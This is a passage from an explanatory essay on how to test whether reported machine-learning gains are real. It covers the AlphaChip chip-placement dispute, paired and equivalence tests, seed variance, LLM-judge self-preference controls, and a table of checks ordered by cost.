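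Annealing reached the lowest proxy cost on six of nine designs, and AlphaChip on the other three. Goldie and colleagues were right that pre-training matters. It lowered AlphaChip's proxy cost from 1.057 to 0.970 on BlackParrot, a large processor design, but annealing reached 0.878. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, the AlphaChip run on BlackParrot cost about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36.

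When the critics ran AlphaChip on Google's public design, it scored 0.761, better than the 0.787 in Google's released results, which suggests that they ran it properly. Annealing scored 0.750, but repeated runs on a similar design varied by about 0.01, so the two methods were practically tied.

The proxy cost is only a rough guide to the finished chip, though. Cheng and colleagues completed 30 AlphaChip layouts of one design with commercial software. Proxy cost had a rank correlation of 0.40 with final wire length and 0.09 with a measure of how far signals miss their deadlines. Annealing's lower proxy costs are therefore weak evidence that it makes better chips, and the same would be true if AlphaChip's were lower.

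Results on the finished layouts were mixed. Annealing produced shorter wires than pre-trained AlphaChip on seven of nine designs, but AlphaChip had better timing on six of the nine, by Cheng and colleagues' count. (Their table seems to support that count only if one takes the better of AlphaChip's results with and without pre-training for each design.) Human experts did better than AlphaChip on five of the six larger designs. A commercial tool, available since 2019, produced the shortest wires on eight of the nine designs and took about 20 minutes on the BlackParrot design.

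AlphaChip's developers also point out that Alphabet has used it in its most advanced chips and that outside chipmakers have extended it. This is good evidence that AlphaChip is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that annealing would have done worse with the same effort. The critics, however, have not been able to test the original claim directly, because the data and code behind the *Nature* article were still not fully available in November 2025. Google's model, pre-trained on 20 varied chip blocks, also did better than one the critics pre-trained on variants of a single block, so wider pre-training might improve AlphaChip further.

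The new tests cast doubt on the general claim that reinforcement learning beats annealing at this task. Some researchers now want to change what the policy optimizes. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that a good layout also depends on factors such as power delivery, and favors learning the reward from human experts' layouts. Annealing can optimize a learned reward too, so researchers would still have to test annealing with the same reward before crediting any improvement to reinforcement learning.

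## Which checks should a paper report before its gain is believed?

Suppose a trained model answers 70% of 500 questions correctly and a trivial baseline answers 66%. Whether the baseline matches the model depends on how precisely the test measures the 4-point gap and how large a gap still counts as a match.

If the two scores came from separate sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the gap would be

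√(0.70 × 0.30 / 500 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 500) ≈ 2.9 points

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 5.8 points, or −1.8 to 9.8. It includes zero, so many papers would report no significant difference. But both systems normally answer the same questions, and only those where one is right and the other wrong affect the gap. Say the trained model wins 40 of these and loses 20. The standard error is then

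√((60/500 − 0.04²) / 500) ≈ 1.5 points

and the interval shrinks to plus or minus 3.0, or 1.0 to 7.0. The trained model is now significantly better, although neither score has changed. The paired calculation needs each system's result on every question, which is one reason to save and publish them.

### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

A small enough test will find no significant difference between almost any two systems. To show that two systems perform about equally well, researchers need an equivalence test, a tool that drug regulators have long used to compare generic medicines with the originals. The researchers choose a margin before the experiment, such as 2 points, and calculate a 90% interval for the gap. They declare a match only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level.)

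In the example, the paired 90% interval runs from 1.5 to 6.5 points, so the control hasn't matched the model within 2 points. Even a tie, with 30 wins each, would fail the test, because the interval would be plus or minus 2.5 points. Five hundred questions are too few for a 2-point margin when the systems disagree this often.

To work out how many questions are enough, Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses the formula

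questions needed = ((1.645 + 0.842) / margin)² × share of questions on which the systems disagree

With a margin of 0.02 and 12% disagreement, as in the example, the formula gives 1,855 questions. Singh intends this number to give two equally good systems an 80% chance of passing. But equally good systems can fail the test in either direction, and the formula accounts for only one direction. Their chance of passing with 1,855 questions is about 60%, and raising it to 80% takes about 2,570 questions. Halving the margin quadruples both question counts.

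Whether two models count as equivalent can depend on the margin, the largest difference treated as negligible, so researchers have to set it before they see the results. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ten pairs of language models that differ in how they send text to specialized parts of the network. Five pairs count as equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the loss, a measure of prediction error, and all ten do with a margin of 0.03.

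The margin for counting a trivial baseline as a match for the trained model should also be small compared with the gain from training. A 2-point margin is reasonable if training gained 20 points, but if training gained 3, a baseline that gained 1.5 would count as a match despite achieving only half the gain. Chen calls a frozen prompt generator comparable to PPO on one group of classification tasks because the two don't differ significantly. The 95% interval for PPO's lead, −2.3 to 2.0 points, supports a match within 3 points but not within 1.

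Two systems can also get the same score by answering different questions correctly. Singh examined 1,707 comparisons between language models and compressed versions of them. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. A control explains a gain more convincingly when it correctly answers most of the questions that the model got right only after training, so a paper should report that overlap along with the scores.

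### Seeds and lucky winners

A paired interval treats both models as fixed, but training the same model again with a different random seed, which changes things like the order of the data, also changes its score. In the mixture-of-experts study, two runs of one design that differed only in their seed had losses 0.013 apart, with a paired interval of 0.005 to 0.021, which counts as a significant difference by that test.

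More test questions don't reduce the variation between training runs. If each method's score has a standard deviation of 2 points across training seeds, the gap between two methods with one run each has a standard error of 2.8 points from seeds alone, however long the test is. Five runs per method reduce it to 1.3 points.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, calculated how likely an equivalence test was to declare a match in a comparison that one of them had published. Two ways of training an image model had scored within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, with two runs per method and an equivalence margin of 0.01. Given the variation between those runs, the test had only about a 3% chance of declaring a match. An 80% chance would have required twelve runs per method, even if the methods were exactly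 equal. The failure to show a match is therefore very little evidence about whether the methods differ.

Language models add another kind of randomness because they usually sample their answers. When Hochlehnert and colleagues changed only the sampling seed, scores on AIME 2024 moved by up to 15 points. For small tests like this one, where a single question is worth over 3 points, they recommend at least ten sampling seeds. Open-RS3, a small model trained with reinforcement learning, had a reported score of 46.7% on AIME 2024, but over ten seeds it averaged 29.7% and its starting model averaged 28.7%. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports 30.9% for Open-RS3, averaged over 32 answers per question.

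Errors do not always favor the trained model. Wu and colleagues compare 14 reported scores with their own standardized ones, and the reported score was higher in eight cases and lower in six. They warn that some of the original papers used a different measure, such as an average over 64 samples.

A paper should state separately how many questions, sampled answers and training runs its error bars cover. Sampling ten answers to each of 30 questions gives a steadier score for those 30 questions, but it doesn't show how the model would do on another year's competition, which may be harder or suit the model less well. It also doesn't show whether a second training run would do as well.

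Selecting the prompt with the best score tends to inflate that score, and an ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for this. One of Chen's prompts scored 80% on the AIME questions used to select it and 48% on the test. Some papers even select on the test set. StablePrompt's usual procedure, which Chen kept for comparability, takes the five prompts with the highest training reward and reports the best test score among them. This inflates the scores of both PPO and the control, so the comparison may still be fair, but neither score is a good estimate of what a user would get.

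To reduce the effect of this luck, Gideoni and colleagues suggest retesting only the top fifth of candidates, which they estimate takes half the resources of testing every candidate that thoroughly. The final winner still needs a test on questions that weren't used to choose it.

### A claim of bias needs a control too

Researchers who say that a score is biased can make the same mistakes as those who report gains. Many papers have warned that language-model judges favor their own responses, which could distort any reward these judges provide. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., ICML 2026) re-tested four earlier studies of this problem.

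The usual measure of self-preference is the probability that a judge votes for its own response when that response is worse than a rival's. A perfect judge scores 0%, but a judge that can't tell the responses apart and guesses at random scores 50% without favoring itself. Such guessing is likely on these questions because the judge answered them badly.

As a control, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's response with one from another model that had also lost to the same rival. They then measured

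self-preference = chance of a vote for its own losing response − chance of a vote for another model's losing response

On MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 32.9%. It was slightly more likely to vote for other models' wrong answers, so the control explained all of its apparent bias. Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 54.1% of the time, and 20.0 points remained after the control. Across all experiments, only 10.4% of the measured bias exceeded the control, and 51% of the earlier examples stayed statistically significant.

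The control also weakened the evidence for a proposed remedy. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), one of the four re-tested studies, reports that judges show less harmful self-preference when they reason at length before voting. With the control in place, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen judges often became more biased.

The other 49% of examples may still contain bias because, as explained earlier, a non-significant result does not establish equivalence. Qwen2.5-7B still favored its own wrong answers on MATH-500 by 9.4 points, but it had only 29 of them, and the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). Roytburg and colleagues accept that self-preference exists, but their results show that the earlier studies greatly overestimated it and often identified the wrong models as the most biased.

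### What researchers already recommend

Several of the papers behind these controls end with advice on reporting. Much of it overlaps:

| Practice | Who recommends it |
|---|---|
| Report uncertainty | Hochlehnert and colleagues (ten seeds on small tests), Wu and colleagues (at least three seeds), Gideoni and colleagues (95% intervals and at least 300 test answers, counting repeats) |
| Declare a margin before claiming a match | Knopov and Shvai, Singh |
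| Name the answer extractor and check it | Lyu, Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Match budgets or report what each method spent | Wu and colleagues, Gideoni and colleagues, Chen |
| Compare with a simple search | Chen, Gideoni and colleagues |
| Report unanswered questions and confidence | Wu and colleagues |
| Check whether the model has seen the test | Wu and colleagues |
| Publish individual responses or results | Hochlehnert and colleagues, Singh |

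Lyu's advice on extractors is the easiest to follow. A paper should name the extractor behind every score, report how often it finds an answer in the starting model's responses, and score the same responses again with a second extractor that also reads answers outside the answer box. The second check can reveal a problem before training begins. Singh gives an example in which changing only the rule for finding the answer raised one model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same responses.

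To compare models at matched budgets, Wu and colleagues want papers to plot both models' accuracy at each number of attempts. A single pair of scores can mislead, since a trained model may be ahead on the first attempt but not by the fiftieth. Chen asks papers on prompt optimizers to report the number of model runs, the number of tokens, the cost in dollars, and the difference between validation and test scores. Gideoni and colleagues add that competing methods need the same model, hints and problem formulation.

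A paper should report how many questions each model leaves unanswered, because a score that counts these as wrong could rise just because the model guesses more. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning left 103. On the questions both models answered, accuracy was 12.5% for the original and 10.0% for the reasoning model. Reinforcement learning probably didn't cause the drop in unanswered questions, since a version trained only on written solutions left 102.

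The recommendations conflict on settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend using the best temperature for each model, whereas Wu and colleagues recommend using the same set-up for both models. The right choice depends on the claim. If a paper claims that training produced a better model than users could get before, each model should have its best settings. If the claim is about what changed inside the model, shared settings rule out a difference in settings as the cause of the gain. Running both comparisons takes little extra work once the models exist.

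The checks in the table also have gaps. The judge test that Wu and colleagues require scores the same responses under several judging prompts and reports the spread. A stock phrase that earns credit under every prompt would pass, so this test can't replace pasting the phrase into the starting model's responses. The table also includes no run with random or wrong rewards, although Spurious Rewards recommends one.

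How often papers follow such advice is hard to say, but small samples suggest that many don't:

- Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None declared a margin in advance, and none came with question-by-question results for the tests it relied on.
- Three of the 17 results in Lyu's survey came with no explanation of how the answers were read.
- Hochlehnert and colleagues list the original AIME settings for 21 reasoning models. Twelve scores used at least ten answers per question, eight used fewer (three of them a single answer), and one gave no number. Token limits ranged from 3,000 to 32,768.

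These samples cover different practices and kinds of paper, so they don't give a rate for the whole field. Singh's claims also come from method papers, model pages and vendors' documentation, where standards may differ.

### The checks in order of cost

No paper needs every check. The table lists them roughly from least to most resource-intensive, with the claim that makes each one necessary. "Matches" means "is within a margin chosen in advance."

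| Check | Main cost | Claim that needs it | Result that defeats the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read both models' saved responses with the same careful extractor | Minutes on a laptop | Training produced more correct answers | The gain disappears |
| Compare the models question by question | Minutes on a laptop | The new model scores higher than the old one | The interval includes zero, which leaves the claim unsupported but not disproved |
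| Score constant answers, pasted stock phrases and shuffled responses | Some extra scoring | A higher score means better content | The constant or phrase earns as much as training did, or shuffled responses show the same rise |
| Compare responses of equal length and layout | Extra scoring and some rewriting | The responses are better, not just longer or tidier | The gain disappears and the extra text adds nothing useful |
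| Ask blind human raters or check facts directly | Raters' time | People get better responses | The raters see no difference, or accuracy doesn't improve |
| Run the starting model again with a good prompt, good settings and enough tokens | Hours of computing | Training added something that prompting couldn't | The starting model matches the trained one |
| Give both models the same number of attempts | The same run, repeated | The model itself is better, apart from any extra search | The starting model matches the trained one at the same number of attempts |
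| Test on questions newer than the model | New questions and another run | The gain is a general ability | The gain appears only on the old questions |
| Run a simple search on the same budget | One more search | Feedback or evolution found the better prompt or program | The simple search matches it |
| Train on length, format, random or wrong rewards | Several training runs | The information in the reward caused the gain | A run without that information matches the real one |
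| Repeat the real training with new seeds | Several training runs | One training method is better than another | The interval across runs includes zero, which again leaves the claim unsupported |

The checks that take little compute should come first because errors in them carry over into those that take more. In the earlier example, an extractor that reads only boxed answers scored a model at 40 before training and 60 after, while a careful one scored it at 53 and 62. Suppose that, as a control, the starting model is trained with a format reward and learns only to box every answer. The box-only extractor scores this control at 53, so the format reward seems to explain 65% of the gain. The careful extractor also scores it at 53, the same as the starting model, so the format reward explains none of the remaining 9 points. A team that had first rescored its saved responses with the careful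 extractor would have known that 11 of the 20 points came from formatting, and could have planned its training runs to explain the other 9.

A paper can't rely on another paper's result instead of running the check itself, because careful reading, voting, a frozen prompt generator and coin-flip rewards each accounted for most of the gain in some experiments and much less in others.

How far down the table a paper's checks should go depends on what it claims. "Our model scores 9 points higher on this test" needs little more than the same extractor for both models and a paired interval. "Our model reasons better" also needs a well-prompted starting model, equal attempts and new questions. Only a claim about what the model learned from the reward needs placebo training. A paper on a prompt optimizer that never changes a model's weights can skip placebo training, but it should still report the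 simple search.

When a control accounts for part of a gain, the paper can still claim the rest if the confidence interval for the difference between the trained model and the control excludes zero.

### Cost and unfair controls

The checks in the first few rows add little cost because they use saved responses. A simple search may even cost less than the method it checks. In Chen's comparison with GPT-4.1-mini, the average cost per task was $7.70 for the control and $11.34 for GEPA. Wu and colleagues concede that their standard makes evaluation more expensive, but consider it worth the expense when the results will be used to justify deploying a model.

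The objection is much stronger for training runs. Three placebo rewards with three seeds each add nine runs, which few teams can afford with a large model. Cost already limited Gideoni and colleagues to one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, even though those runs were much cheaper than training a large model. Knopov and Shvai suggest running a small pilot to measure how much the scores vary, then calculating how many runs the full comparison needs. A small pilot can easily underestimate the variation, so they advise planning with a high estimate.

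Placebo results often don't carry over from one model to another, so running the placebo on a smaller model to save money may not substitute for running it on the model in the paper. Coin-flip rewards that helped one Qwen model did little for OLMo, and the format gain in Lyu's 7B pairs nearly vanished in the 32B pair. A team that can't afford the control on its own model can still report the gain without claiming what caused it.

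Developers of learned methods sometimes complain that critics tune the simple baseline harder than the method, and this does happen, as with the simulated annealing in the chip-placement dispute. Chen also gave the control more than 11 times its original budget on HoVer after a weak first run, though this only matched GEPA's budget. How much the extra effort matters depends on what the baseline is meant to show. Even a heavily tuned baseline can prove that a score doesn't require the learned method, but any claim that the baseline needs fewer resources or is easier to use has to count the tuning. Reporting the baseline's score before and after the extra effort lets readers judge both claims.

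Critics can also keep trying controls until one appears to match the learned method. Suppose the method is truly 4 points better than every control, and each measured gap has a standard error of 2 points. A single control then has about a 2% chance of appearing to tie or win. With ten controls and independent errors, the chance that at least one does is about 21%. Researchers who propose a new method are instead tempted to report only the controls that failed to match it.

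Choosing the controls and the margin in advance limits both problems. Lyu set the threshold for the 32B pair in advance, and restricted the main finding to smaller models when the result fell below it. A written plan still leaves room for interpretation, and Singh's allowed two readings of which margin to use. Under one reading, 1 of 12 claims was tested on too few questions, and under the other, 5 were. Singh published a count of 4 based on the second reading, then decided it was wrong and returned to a count of 1, out of 11 claims. Readers can follow these changes only because Singh recorded them.

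Some good controls come from looking at the results, though. For example, nobody can list a model's stock phrases before it has learned them. Researchers can look for such a control in half of the responses and test it on the other half, which removes most of the advantage it gets from being chosen to fit the results.

Finally, a higher score may be useful whatever caused it. A program that reads only boxed answers works better with a model that boxes them, and a company using that program needn't care whether the model has become better at mathematics. This is a fair defense of the model, but it doesn't support a claim about reasoning. A claim of usefulness also needs its own evidence, because a change that helps one user may not help another. Boxed answers don't help people who read the answers themselves. If a model's score rises because it guesses more often, people who can check each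 answer may benefit, but those who trust the answers will get more wrong ones. And if a worked example in the prompt also gets the model to box its answers, the company doesn't need to pay for training.
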